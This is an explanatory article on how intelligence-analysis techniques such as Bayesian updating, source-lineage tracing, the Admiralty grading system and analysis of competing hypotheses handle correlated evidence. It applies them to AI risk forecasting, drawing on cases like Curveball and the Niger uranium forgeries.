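# Intelligence-analysis methods for correlated evidence in AI risk forecasting

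## What is correlated evidence, and why does it matter for AI forecasts?

Correlated evidence is evidence whose pieces overlap because they share a source, an instrument or a cause. If two newspapers print the same agency story, a reader who counts them as two confirmations will be more certain than they should be. People who forecast the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) can make the same mistake when they estimate, for example, the probability that an AI system will cause mass casualties before 2040. Because such events have no track record, forecasters rely on test results, expert surveys, incident reports and one another's arguments, and several of these may come from a single observation.

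Intelligence analysts have long worked under similar conditions, and some of them use structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. According to the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), the people who devised them were mostly former intelligence officers, who wanted to stop teams from settling early on one explanation and then collecting support for it. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which analysts use a matrix to compare each item of evidence with every rival hypothesis. In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities on defined questions, and organisers score them once the answers are known. Superforecasters are generalists with an exceptional record of accuracy in these tournaments. In both intelligence work and tournaments,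 people can mistake agreement that comes from a shared source for confirmation. An analyst may hear the same rumour from an embassy and an allied service, and a hundred tournament entrants may all have read the same chart.

### Hypotheses, likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) uses "hypothesis" to mean any possible explanation or conclusion that an analyst intends to test against evidence. Evidence is diagnostic if it is more probable under some of the rival hypotheses than under others. Heuer, who developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for intelligence analysts, gives the example of fever. A high temperature is a good sign that a patient is ill but a poor guide to which illness they have, because so many illnesses cause fever.

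The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account of trials at the CIA, Zlotnick (1972) imagines foreign troops deploying to a border. If an analyst thinks the deployment is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2. An observation with a ratio of 1 has no diagnostic value, and one with a ratio below 1 is evidence against the hypothesis.

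Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, states how far an observation should move a belief. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

**revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The revised odds then serve as the prior odds for the next item. In the CIA trials, analysts supplied only the likelihood ratios, and a computer kept the running odds. Zlotnick justified this by citing, with caution, some psychological research suggesting that people judge single items better than they sum up a whole body of evidence.

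Most real items of evidence are weak. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes CIA reports from the 1970s on the chance of war in the Middle East and works through one item, a radio statement by Israel's finance minister that the economy was one of war and scarcity. He supposes that an analyst starts at 10% for an Israeli offensive within 30 days, and thinks the statement 99% likely if Israel is planning one and 80% likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.24, which raises the probability only to 12%. Schweitzer considers it a merit of the method that many small items can outweigh a large one. This is also a danger, because if an analyst treats ten such items as independent, they raise the probability from 10% to about 48%, even if all ten echo the same speech.

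### Three reports, or one report three times

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI model can carry out a complex cyberattack without human help. The forecaster then receives a report that is four times as likely if the model has this ability as if it lacks it. This multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to even, and raises the probability to 50%. (These figures are invented, as are those in the other AI examples below unless they come from a named work.)

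Now suppose there are three reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If they are independent, the ratios multiply to 64, the odds become 16 to 1, and the probability is 94%. But suppose the second and third reports only copy the first. Once the first is out, the copies would appear whether or not the model can do what they claim, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 50%. A forecaster who cannot tell these two cases apart does not know whether the probability should be 50% or 94%.

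The multiplication is valid if the items of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know which hypothesis is true, learning one item tells us nothing about another. Such items can still be related when we don't know which hypothesis is true. An earlier CIA article, *Theorem for Prediction*, describes an experiment in which students judged odds after successive draws of poker chips. In a simple example with chips, someone draws from one of two bags, one mostly red and one mostly blue, and puts each chip back. For an onlooker who doesn't know which bag it is, a red chip makes another red chip more likely, but an onlooker who knows the bag learns nothing about the second draw from the first. Items of good evidence should agree because the hypothesis is true, and conditional independence fails when they also agree for some other reason.

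When two items of evidence are correlated, Bayes' rule still holds, but the likelihood ratio for the second must take the first into account. This ratio is the probability of the second report, given the first, if the hypothesis is true, divided by the same probability if it is false. Copying is only one way for the ratio to move closer to 1. Zlotnick describes a large power that has threatened a small neighbour with warnings, propaganda and military alerts. Reports then arrive that its troops are moving to the border. Taken alone, these reports would favour the invasion hypothesis. But by then the only believable version of "no invasion" is one in which the large power applies every pressure short of invading. The troops would move in that case too, so the ratio is close to 1 even though no report was copied from another.

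Zlotnick adds that items of evidence can be independent under one hypothesis and dependent under another. If the AI model in the example really is capable, three laboratories may each discover this independently, but if it isn't, their three positive results may all come from one faulty test they share.

### Between a copy and an independent report

Most sources are neither exact copies of each other nor fully independent. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. If he had bought two different papers that both relied on one wire report, he would have learned a little more than from a second copy, but less than from two separate investigations.

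How much more depends on the strength of the overlap. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which examines how generative AI produces false findings in science, gives a minimal model in which *n* results all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another around a common signal. They carry as much evidence, on average, as a smaller number of independent results, and in that model the effective number works out at *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). Applied as a rough guide to three reports with a likelihood ratio of 4 and a prior of 20%, the formula gives these values:

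| Correlation between the reports | Effective number of reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 64 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 5 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 50% |

Even a modest correlation greatly reduces how much the reports add as evidence. Adding more reports of the same kind doesn't make up for this. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of reports never passes 2, and the probability never passes 80%. Real reports rarely all share the same correlation, and forecasters don't know its value, so the table is a guide to the size of the problem, not a method for calculating a forecast.

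Schweitzer's office had a blunter remedy, which was to have analysts rate only one of any items they saw as overlapping. This prevents copies from being counted twice, but it discards whatever the other items add. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), on how large language models combine reports, uses artificial reports that start from a shared source and then pick up random errors of their own, so the correct weight can be calculated at every degree of dependence. Short of complete copying, agreeing reports from such a source always deserve more weight together than one independent report, so analysts can discount overlapping evidence too much as well as too little.

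### Why people miss the overlap

Enke and Zimmermann (2017), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people make the correction when they have all the information they need to do so. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated an unknown number from the signals of four equally reliable computers. In one round the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, for which the best estimate is the average, 7.75. One group saw those four numbers. Another group saw the 12 and then the average of 12 with each of the others: 10.5, 11 and 6. Both sets hold the same information, because the other three signals can be worked out from the averages, but a person who treats the second set as four independent signals counts the 12 several times and arrives at 9.88. The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

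Nine of the ten rounds showed a significant difference in the predicted direction. Most people who saw the overlapping numbers either corrected for the overlap in full or hardly at all, and tripling the payment for accuracy did not help. Yet the bias nearly vanished when there were only two computers, and the great majority answered correctly after working with both kinds of information in turn. So they could do the arithmetic, but most of them did not think to correct for the overlap. This is encouraging for any procedure that makes people ask where a number came from, but these participants had a diagram of who had heard what from whom, which forecasters seldom have.

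People may not learn from experience to avoid double counting. In the round just described, the true number was 10, so the mistaken estimate of 9.88 was closer than the correct one. This kind of double counting makes beliefs move too far up or down each time, depending on what the shared source reported, but it does not push them in one direction over many cases.

Forecasters who consult AI systems face a new version of this problem. Three AI agents that share a model family, a collection of documents or an upstream tool may supply much less independent information than three separate sources would, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026). Most of the models in its experiments heavily discounted exact repetition, but repetition is harder to recognise when three differently worded answers draw on one document. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for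 multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong on about one question in twenty million. With a correlation of 0.2 in the simulation's underlying variables, that rises to about one in two thousand, and with 0.5 to about one in 67. Because the panels are simulated, they do not establish how correlated real AI advisers are.

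A human reader's own information can also overlap with an AI system's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI system's signal as independent of their own when it is not. The overlap means the signal adds less to what the person already knows, and giving it full weight anyway makes their judgment worse.

Forecasters sometimes knowingly assume independence where it doesn't hold. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) estimates the probability that AI systems are conscious from more than 200 indicators. The model treats indicators under the same heading as conditionally independent, which its builders call unrealistic because many indicators reflect capabilities with a common cause. They accept the risk of double counting because correlations are hard to specify and each added parameter increases the risk of overfitting.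 They also expect the model's structure to provide some protection, since related indicators must act through a shared intermediate feature with its own prior probability. This is a reasonable defence of a first model, but it doesn't justify taking the resulting probabilities at face value. The builders themselves advise against doing so, though chiefly because the starting probability was arbitrary.

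### One observation, several questions

Several reports with one origin are a problem even for a forecaster with only one question to answer. A different problem arises when one observation bears on several questions. Suppose a careful test finds that an AI model can work unaided for days on large software projects. This finding bears on whether AI will automate most AI research by 2035 and on whether criminals will use AI to shut down a national power grid by then. A forecaster is right to raise both probabilities, because the finding has a likelihood ratio for each question and the forecaster applies each ratio once.

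Beliefs about the two questions now move together, as they should, so it would be a mistake to combine them as if the events were independent. Suppose both events depend on whether AI progress stays fast, which the forecaster thinks is 50% likely. If progress stays fast, each event has a 40% chance, independently of the other. If it doesn't, neither happens. Each event therefore has a 20% probability. Multiplying 20% by 20% gives a 4% chance of both, but the correct figure is half of 40% × 40%, or 8%. The same mistake overstates the chance of at least one event, giving 36% instead of 32%.

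If the test result is four times as likely under fast progress as under slow, the probability of fast progress rises from 50% to 80%. The probability of each event becomes 32%, and the probability of both becomes 12.8%. The single result changes three forecasts without being counted twice.

Contingent thinking means asking what one uncertain answer would imply about another. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026), a work of economic theory, proves that under its assumptions, people who never do this will treat the two answers as independent given what they have observed. A forecaster who works through a list of AI questions one at a time is in much the same position, and so can miss links between the answers.

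The forecaster can still double count evidence across questions. After raising both probabilities because of the software test, the forecaster may argue that automated research now looks more likely, that it would give criminals stronger tools, and that the power-grid forecast should therefore go up again. This second increase counts the test result twice. It would be sound if the new confidence in automated research came from other evidence, such as a developer's records of how much research its systems already do.

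## How do intelligence analysts check that sources are independent?

Analysts check that sources are independent by tracing each claim's source lineage, the chain from the published claim back to the observation it rests on. They do this to tell whether a new report adds evidence or only repeats it. They mark the claims that share an origin, and judge whether the person at the origin was in a position to know and whether that person had a reason to lie. They then weigh each group of dependent reports together. If an origin turns out to be false, they review everything that relied on it.

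### Tracing claims to their origins

Suppose an analyst has four reports that a certain factory makes missile engines. (The example is invented.) The analyst asks the author of each one how they know:

| Report | Basis for the claim | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Embassy cable | A businessman heard it from an engineer at the factory | The engineer |
| Allied service's report | The service interviewed the same engineer | The engineer |
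| Newspaper article | Officials who had read the allied report told a journalist | The engineer |
| Satellite photograph | The image shows a new test stand beside the factory | The photograph |

The four reports have two origins. The allied interview is the closest to the engineer, so the analyst should rely on it and treat the cable and the article as repetitions of the same claim. The article is an example of circular reporting, in which one claim returns through several channels and looks like corroboration. This is hardest to notice when an agency shares a claim with an ally, the ally repeats it in its own report, and the agency takes that report as confirmation.

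Although the photograph is a separate observation, the engineer's story may have influenced how it was interpreted. An interpreter who already knew the story may have seen a test stand where they would otherwise have seen a crane. The analyst therefore needs to ask what the interpreter knew beforehand.

Some chains of reporting lead back to a document. The WMD (Silberman-Robb) Commission, a presidential inquiry into the intelligence failure over Iraq, describes an example in its *Case Study* (2005). In 2002, US agencies had three reports about a deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger, and from early October they could also have examined documents describing the deal. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received the documents, its experts immediately recognised them as forgeries. One document gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday, July 7, 2000, which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded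 that the original reporting was based on the same forgeries, and it recalled all three reports in April 2003, after the invasion of Iraq had begun.

Two training manuals, both called *A Tradecraft Primer*, describe how to make such checks routine. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) includes a technique called the quality of information check. According to the online summary *Quality of Information Check*, analysts build a database of their sources by type and date, review all of them for accuracy and identify the most critical ones. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) lists questions to ask of each report, such as who wrote it, what has changed since the information was first collected, and whether the source knew it at first, second or third hand. It also warns of circular reporting. Such questions are needed because reports may be consistent only through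 redundancy, as Heuer explains in his chapter on evaluating evidence.

### Access, motive and the Admiralty grades

The Defense Intelligence Agency advises analysts to judge the source and the information separately, because an excellent source may openly pass on third- or fourth-hand information. Analysts ask about the source's access, motivation, background and past reporting. They also ask whether the officer who wrote the report added anything, for example by suggesting coordinates for a village that the source had only mentioned.

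The Admiralty system, named after the British naval authority, records the two judgments as a letter and a number. NATO forces and many police services use versions of it, with small differences in wording:

| Letter | How far analysts trust the source | Number | How far they believe the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely | 1 | Other, independent sources confirm it |
| B | In most cases | 2 | It is probably true |
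| C | To a fair degree | 3 | It may be true |
| D | Only a little | 4 | They doubt it |
| E | Not at all | 5 | They think it improbable |
| F | They cannot tell | 6 | They cannot tell |

A reliable source may pass on an improbable story (A5), and an unreliable one may report something that others confirm (E1). F and 6 mean the analyst has no basis for a judgment, so they are not the worst marks on the scale. A source with no record would normally start at F.

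Analysts assign the middle credibility grades by asking whether a report makes sense and fits what they already know, a test that a well-informed liar can pass. The top grade requires independent confirmation, meaning that someone else arrived at the same information by another route. If the confirming report is a copy, analysts raise the grade from 2 to 1 without having learned anything new. Readers cannot detect this mistake from the finished grade, because "B1" does not show what confirmed the report.

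A credibility grade is not a likelihood ratio, because it can depend on what the analyst already believes. An analyst who calls a report "probably true" partly because it fits their existing view, and then uses the report to strengthen that view, has counted the view twice.

### What US analysts must disclose about their sources

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has rules that cover parts of this check. Under its Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), analysts must cite a source whenever a specific judgment depends on it, and they should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. For example, an analyst who read about an AI model's test score in a newspaper would look for the developer's own report. Analysts should also describe whatever affects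 a source's quality, such as its access, motivation, possible bias and whether anyone has validated it. ODNI strongly encourages them to add a summary of the whole source base, explaining which sources matter most and which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another.

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine standards for analytic work. The first requires analysts to describe their sources properly, and the third requires them to distinguish information from their own assumptions and judgments. Later amendments cover training and the office that hears analysts' complaints, and don't change these standards. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes a separate citation standard for public and commercial material, dated December 2024.

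Neither directive requires analysts to group reports by origin. The summary that would best reveal a shared origin is optional, and ODNI does not define meaningful corroboration. An analyst could therefore cite a hundred reports correctly without telling readers that they all came from one person.

### The Curveball case

In October 2002, before the Iraq war, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because they believed it was making them in mobile plants. They were wrong, and nearly all their information about the plants came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. According to the WMD Commission, a foreign intelligence service interviewed him, refused to give the Americans direct access, and passed the results to Defense HUMINT, the Pentagon's service for human sources. Defense HUMINT distributed almost 100 reports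 based on the interviews between January 2000 and September 2001.

The October estimate attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources. Besides Curveball there were three, with one report each:

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA concluded that he had made them up, and recalled them in May 2004 |
| An asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted his own report in October 2003, but nobody recalled it |
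| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002, yet analysts were using his report again by July |
| A fourth source | 1 | The Commission considered this source problematic too, but the details are classified |

Curveball's fabrication and the false corroboration by others were separate problems, and different checks might have caught them. Grouping his reports would have shown that a hundred of them had a single origin, but not that he was lying. To discover the lie, someone had to test his access and motives. Defense HUMINT did not try, because its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought validation was the analysts' job. But analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent, technically plausible and in keeping with the access he claimed. After the war, investigators learned from his supervisors,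 friends and family that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. Travel records showed that he was abroad during a fatal accident in 1998 that he claimed to have witnessed.

As far as anyone has established, the false corroboration did not come from copying. The CIA found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or any other organisation had directed Curveball. The Commission does not explain why the stories matched, but people who have never met can invent similar stories if they want similar things from the same listeners. The CIA suspected that Curveball wanted permanent asylum. Tracing each story to its origin would have led to different people, so it might have made the agreement look like stronger evidence than it was.

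The last check, reassessing everything after a source is discredited, should have removed the exile group's source. Defense HUMINT had issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise that the report was his, which was not always obvious from the text. His claim went into the October estimate and then into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

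Analysts also thought that physical and documentary evidence supported Curveball. A CIA memorandum of December 2002 cited the technical detail of his account, confirmation that buildings he had described existed, and American contractors' finding that his design would work. The evidence about the buildings and the design did not come from him, but it did little to show whether his account was true. The design would have worked whether or not Iraq had built it, and a CIA officer who distrusted him argued that the evidence about the sites showed only that he had been there. Checking that evidence is independent does not establish whether it bears on the part of the claim that is in doubt. The memorandum also reported that several foreign services had judged his core reporting reliable at a meeting in 2001, but they were all assessing the same account from him.

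The corroboration became more directly circular after the invasion of Iraq. In May 2003, the CIA presented two captured trailers as probable mobile weapons plants. When officials showed Curveball photographs of the trailers, he picked out components that he said resembled those he had described. The trailers were supposed to corroborate his account, but the case that they were weapons plants now relied partly on his word. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

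The estimate did not make its dependence on Curveball clear, so even people who doubted him misjudged how much his reporting mattered. The head of the CIA division that dealt with the foreign service heard in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. He told the WMD Commission that this had seemed "no big deal" because he assumed other reporting supported the case. Participants disagree about who heard such warnings. McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, has said he did not know before Powell's speech that some of its material came from a likely fabricator.

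### When the second report may be a copy

Analysts often cannot tell whether one source got a claim from another, but they can estimate the probability that it did. In section one's formula for correlated reports, overlap was a matter of degree, but here the second report is either a copy or not, and the analyst does not know which.

Suppose that each of two sources will report a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and that there is a 50% chance that the second source merely copies the first. (These figures are illustrations, as are the others in this part.) If the claim is true, the first source reports it with probability 0.8. The second then reports it for certain if copying, and with probability 0.8 if not, which averages out at 0.9. If the claim is false, the corresponding figures are 0.2 and 0.6. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore:

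**(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.72 / 0.12 = 6**

Two independent reports would have a joint ratio of 16. From a prior of 20%, a ratio of 6 gives a probability of 60%, while 16 gives 80%. The same calculation with other chances of copying gives these results:

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 80% |
| 10% | 11.7 | 75% |
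| 25% | 8.5 | 68% |
| 50% | 6 | 60% |
| 75% | 4.75 | 54% |
| 100% | 4 | 50% |

A 10% chance that one source copied the other cuts the joint likelihood ratio by more than a quarter. If the claim is false, two independent sources will both report it only 4% of the time, so as the chance of copying rises, copying soon becomes the most likely explanation for a false agreement.

When two reports agree, the second is more likely to be a copy, because a copier always agrees with the first source and an independent source sometimes would not. If the chance of copying was 50% before the second report, the agreement raises it to 67%. The claim's probability is 50% if the second report is a copy and 80% if it is independent, so weighting these figures by the updated chances gives 60%. A simple average gives 65%, which is too high because it still uses the original 50% chance of copying. If the analyst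 can find out where the second source got the claim, the probability will move to either 50% or 80%, so the enquiry may be more useful than a third report of uncertain origin.

The model also shows how much an analyst should lower the probability when a source is discredited. Suppose the first source turns out to be a fabricator who would have made the claim whether or not it was true. The second report may be a copy of the fabrication, so its likelihood ratio is now 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, and the probability should fall to 27%. An analyst who had treated the reports as independent would discard only the first and lower the probability from 80% to 50%. Heuer warns that impressions tend to persist even after the evidence for them has been discredited, which is a reason to recalculate from the prior instead of simply adjusting the old conclusion.

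### Secret origins and shared assumptions

Checking independence is harder when the origin of a claim is secret. Curveball's handlers would not let the Americans question him until March 2004. Another foreign service reaffirmed its view that his core reporting was reliable, but declined to give details of sources who might corroborate it. It is harder still for people outside government, because under ODNI's rules agencies remove sourcing information from analysis before they publish it. An analyst who can't see the sourcing can still estimate the chance of copying, but the estimate will be a guess, so it is better to try several values than to settle on one.

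Full access to the origins may not be enough either, because independent observations can depend on the same mistaken assumption. The agencies believed that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons mainly because of satellite images of trucks moving to and from ammunition depots. At about 11 sites, analysts saw signs such as a type of tanker truck that Iraq had regularly used in chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. The sightings were real, but they were evidence of chemical weapons only if those signs still meant what they had meant before. The WMD Commission concluded that the agencies had relied too heavily on these signs.

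Suppose that, when the assumption is sound, a site shows these signs with probability 0.8 if Iraq is moving chemical weapons and 0.2 if it is not. When the assumption is wrong, the probability is 0.8 either way. An analyst who is sure of the assumption and treats 11 sightings as independent gets a joint likelihood ratio of more than four million. If the analyst instead allows a one-in-five chance that the assumption is wrong, the ratio is 2.5 after the first sighting, 4 after two and almost exactly 5 after all 11. More sightings of this kind cannot raise the ratio above 5, so an analyst who starts with a probability of 20% cannot get above 56%. To exceed that limit, the analyst has to test the assumption itself, for instance by finding out what else the trucks carry.

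Assumptions also affect whom analysts believe. In the Commission's judgment, the failure over biological weapons stemmed mainly from strong prevailing beliefs about Iraq, which led analysts to accept Curveball's reporting as sufficient. They found him credible because his story fitted what they expected, and his reports then helped to turn their view that Iraq could have biological weapons into a statement that it did. When satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile plants used, analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, writes in his foreword to Heuer's book that analysts too often process new information through their existing model instead of using it to reassess the model's premises. A record of sources will not reveal this habit, because the assumption comes from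 the analyst. To expose it, the analyst has to ask how likely the same evidence would be if another explanation were true.

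## How does analysis of competing hypotheses treat dependent evidence?

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has no step for dependent evidence, and analysts can complete its matrix without comparing the items of evidence with one another. They give each item its own row, so a claim that reaches them three times can fill three rows and count three times against the same hypothesis. Heuer designed the method instead to keep analysts from settling early on one answer when most of their evidence would fit other answers too. The matrix lets them compare the answers side by side, which few people can do in their heads.

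### The eight steps

1. **List the hypotheses.** A group of analysts with different perspectives suggests every possibility before judging any. There is no correct number, but more than seven may be unmanageable. Analysts should keep a hypothesis that nothing yet supports, and drop it only when they have evidence against it.
2. **List the evidence and arguments.** The list includes the analysts' own assumptions, and also anything they would expect to see under a hypothesis but have not seen.
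3. **Fill in the matrix.** The hypotheses go across the top and the evidence down the side. Analysts take one row at a time and mark the item as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
4. **Refine the matrix.** Analysts reword, add or combine hypotheses, and move rows that do not help to choose between them to a separate list.
5. **Draw tentative conclusions.** Analysts now work down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
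6. **Test the conclusion.** Analysts pick out the few items that drive the result and ask what would follow if those items were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
7. **Report on all the hypotheses.** The report gives the relative likelihood of each and explains why the analysts rejected the alternatives.
8. **Name future signs.** Analysts state in advance which observations would change their minds.

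A hypothesis's inconsistency score is the number of inconsistencies in its column. Heuer prefers this score to a count of supporting items because analysts can list a lot of evidence that fits almost any reasonable hypothesis, but a single item that clearly conflicts with a hypothesis may be enough to reject it.

The same reasoning explains why analysts delete evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well. Heuer illustrates this with invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein has no diagnostic value, because he might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten an attack and do nothing. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so deleting it leaves the odds unchanged. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq plans to retaliate.

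But evidence can be consistent with both hypotheses without having a likelihood ratio of 1. An analyst could reasonably mark an observation as consistent with each hypothesis if its probability were 90% under one and 30% under the other. Five such observations, if independent, would multiply the odds by 243. In a matrix marked only "consistent" and "inconsistent", all five would look undiagnostic, and the analyst might delete them.

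### When three rows share one origin

Suppose a fuel tank explodes at a military base, and analysts want to know whether the cause was an accident or sabotage. (The case is invented, and so are the probabilities attached to it below.) They fill in this matrix:

| Evidence | H1: accident | H2: sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| E1. A guard says he saw strangers beside the tank | Inconsistent | Consistent |
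| E2. A newspaper reports strangers beside the tank | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| E3. An allied service reports strangers beside the tank | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| E4. Investigators find no trace of explosives | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| E5. Instruments show pressure in the tank rising for six hours | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| **Inconsistency score** | **3** | **2** |

Sabotage has the lower score, so the analysts prefer it. They then discover that the newspaper got its story from the guard and the allied service got it from the newspaper. When they merge the three rows, the accident hypothesis has one inconsistency and sabotage has two, so the verdict reverses even though they have learned nothing new about the explosion itself.

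The analysts should also check the other rows just as carefully. If the lack of explosives and the pressure readings both came from a base commander who wanted to hide a breach of security, those rows would merge too, and the score would be one against one. An analyst who traces only the evidence against a favoured hypothesis can use merging to get the answer they want.

Dependence can also make a deleted row important. Suppose the duty roster shows that the guard was at a distant gate all night. The roster is equally likely whether the explosion was an accident or sabotage, so it has no diagnostic value on its own, and an analyst following Step 4 would remove it. But it also makes the guard's statement almost worthless as evidence. Facts about a source often affect the value of other evidence in this way, which is a good reason to return to the separate list of deleted items.

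### The case against ACH, and the defence

Psychologists who study intelligence analysts object that the row-by-row procedure discourages attention to dependencies between items. In Step 3 the analyst asks how E2 relates to each hypothesis, then moves on to E3. An analyst can fill in every cell without asking how E2 relates to E1, which is the question that would expose the copied story. The layout may even hide the problem, because three rows look like three separate findings.

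A second criticism, from the psychologist David Mandel, is that ACH misapplies falsification, the idea that scientists should test theories by trying to refute them. An analyst who considers only the evidence against each hypothesis may reject a true one, which replaces the confirmation bias that ACH is supposed to cure with a disconfirmation bias. Sound judgment requires weighing the evidence on both sides. Intelligence also rarely refutes a hypothesis outright. For example, an accident could have happened while strangers were standing beside the tank. Counting only the evidence against each hypothesis also favours vague hypotheses, because they predict too little to conflict with much of the evidence.

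Heuer accepts part of this. He calls the count of inconsistencies only a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than the rest and a plus or minus cannot express degrees of conflict. He insists that the analyst must make the decision, and that an analyst who disagrees with the matrix should look for whatever they left out of it. He says no procedure can guarantee a correct answer, but he does claim that ACH leaves a record of the reasoning. A colleague who sees three rows about strangers can ask where each came from, which is much harder to do with an essay containing the phrase "several sources report intruders".

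Step 6 is the best opportunity to catch shared origins. Heuer tells analysts to examine the sources of their key evidence, consider whether an opponent could have manipulated it, and return to the original material if necessary. An analyst who did this for all three reports of strangers would trace them to the guard. But analysts may test only one row at a time. If they remove the guard's statement but keep the two copies, the hypotheses tie at two inconsistencies each. If they remove all three reports, the accident hypothesis has no inconsistencies and sabotage still has two. If the matrix held a fourth such report, deleting any single row would leave sabotage ahead, so no row would appear critical. Repeating a claim therefore makes each copy seem less important, and analysts become less likely to recheck it.

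ACH can also help with evidence that has a common cause, provided the analysts make that cause part of a hypothesis. In 1998 US intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer argues that analysts using ACH would certainly have considered that India might be preparing a test and concealing it. If so, a single act of concealment could explain why many sources showed no sign of a test. Ten such sources are then much weaker evidence against a test than ten independent failures to find one. Heuer's reasoning is sound, though it is easier in hindsight to be confident that analysts would have listed the right hypothesis.

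### Merging rows and splitting hypotheses

Merging dependent rows is the simplest repair. It takes no mathematics, but the analyst needs to know where each claim came from and must decide what counts as one item. It also loses any information the other items add, such as the fact that the guard's story held up in a second interview. The CIA's rule of rating only one of several overlapping items has the same drawback.

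Another repair is to change the hypotheses. Zlotnick observed that intelligence analysts seek conditional independence, whether or not they have heard of it, by replacing hypotheses that no longer fit the evidence. They may also divide a broad hypothesis, such as "no invasion", into narrower versions. In the tank example, an analyst could divide "accident" into "an accident, and the guard is honest" and "an accident, and the guard invented the strangers". If the guard invented them, his statement and its copies are expected, so all three rows become consistent with an accident.

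Adding an explanation to a hypothesis can make it rank too high. "An accident, and the guard invented the strangers" has no inconsistencies, so it ranks above sabotage, even though the analyst has produced no evidence that the guard lied. Zlotnick points out that an analyst who uses Bayes' rule must give an initial opinion about each subhypothesis. An accident combined with a lying guard would therefore start with a lower probability than an accident alone. An ordinary ACH matrix has no place for starting probabilities, so an analyst can rescue almost any hypothesis this way. Because assumptions count as evidence in ACH, the analyst can reduce this risk by adding a row such as "the guard has no known reason to lie", but someone has to think of it.

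### How the CIA grouped reports in its Bayesian experiments

The CIA tried a numerical alternative long before Heuer's book appeared. Its experiments with Bayes' rule began in 1967 and led to regular reports in the 1970s. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes a test that replayed the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to estimate the odds that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba. The experimenters set the odds at ten to one against as of January 1962. Updating on the evidence, they reached three to one against by mid-September and even odds by the end of the first week of October.

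Their main technical problem was deciding what counted as one item. If they had treated every report as an item, a heavily reported event would have outweighed a more important one that few people had noticed. They therefore used events as the units of evidence and combined items so closely related that rating them separately would have been double counting. For example, they treated successive photographs of work on one anti-aircraft missile site as a single unit, and did the same with broadcasts on the same propaganda theme.

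One unit, on friction between Cuba and the Soviet Union, combined four developments: the removal of a veteran Cuban Communist, Soviet press comment on it, a clandestine report of Castro's private complaints, and his brother's muted departure from Moscow. The analysts thought this friction slightly less likely if missiles were coming, and gave it a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1.2. To discount for doubtful reporting, they raised the ratio to the power of 0.8, their reliability rating on a scale from 0 to 1, which lowers the odds on missiles by about 14%. If they had rated the four developments separately and given each the same figures, the odds would have fallen by about 44%.

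Further reports of an event could raise only its reliability rating, which cannot exceed 1, so repetition could never give the event more weight than its full likelihood ratio. This limits the harm from copied reports, but an analyst who mistakes them for confirmation will still set the rating too high.

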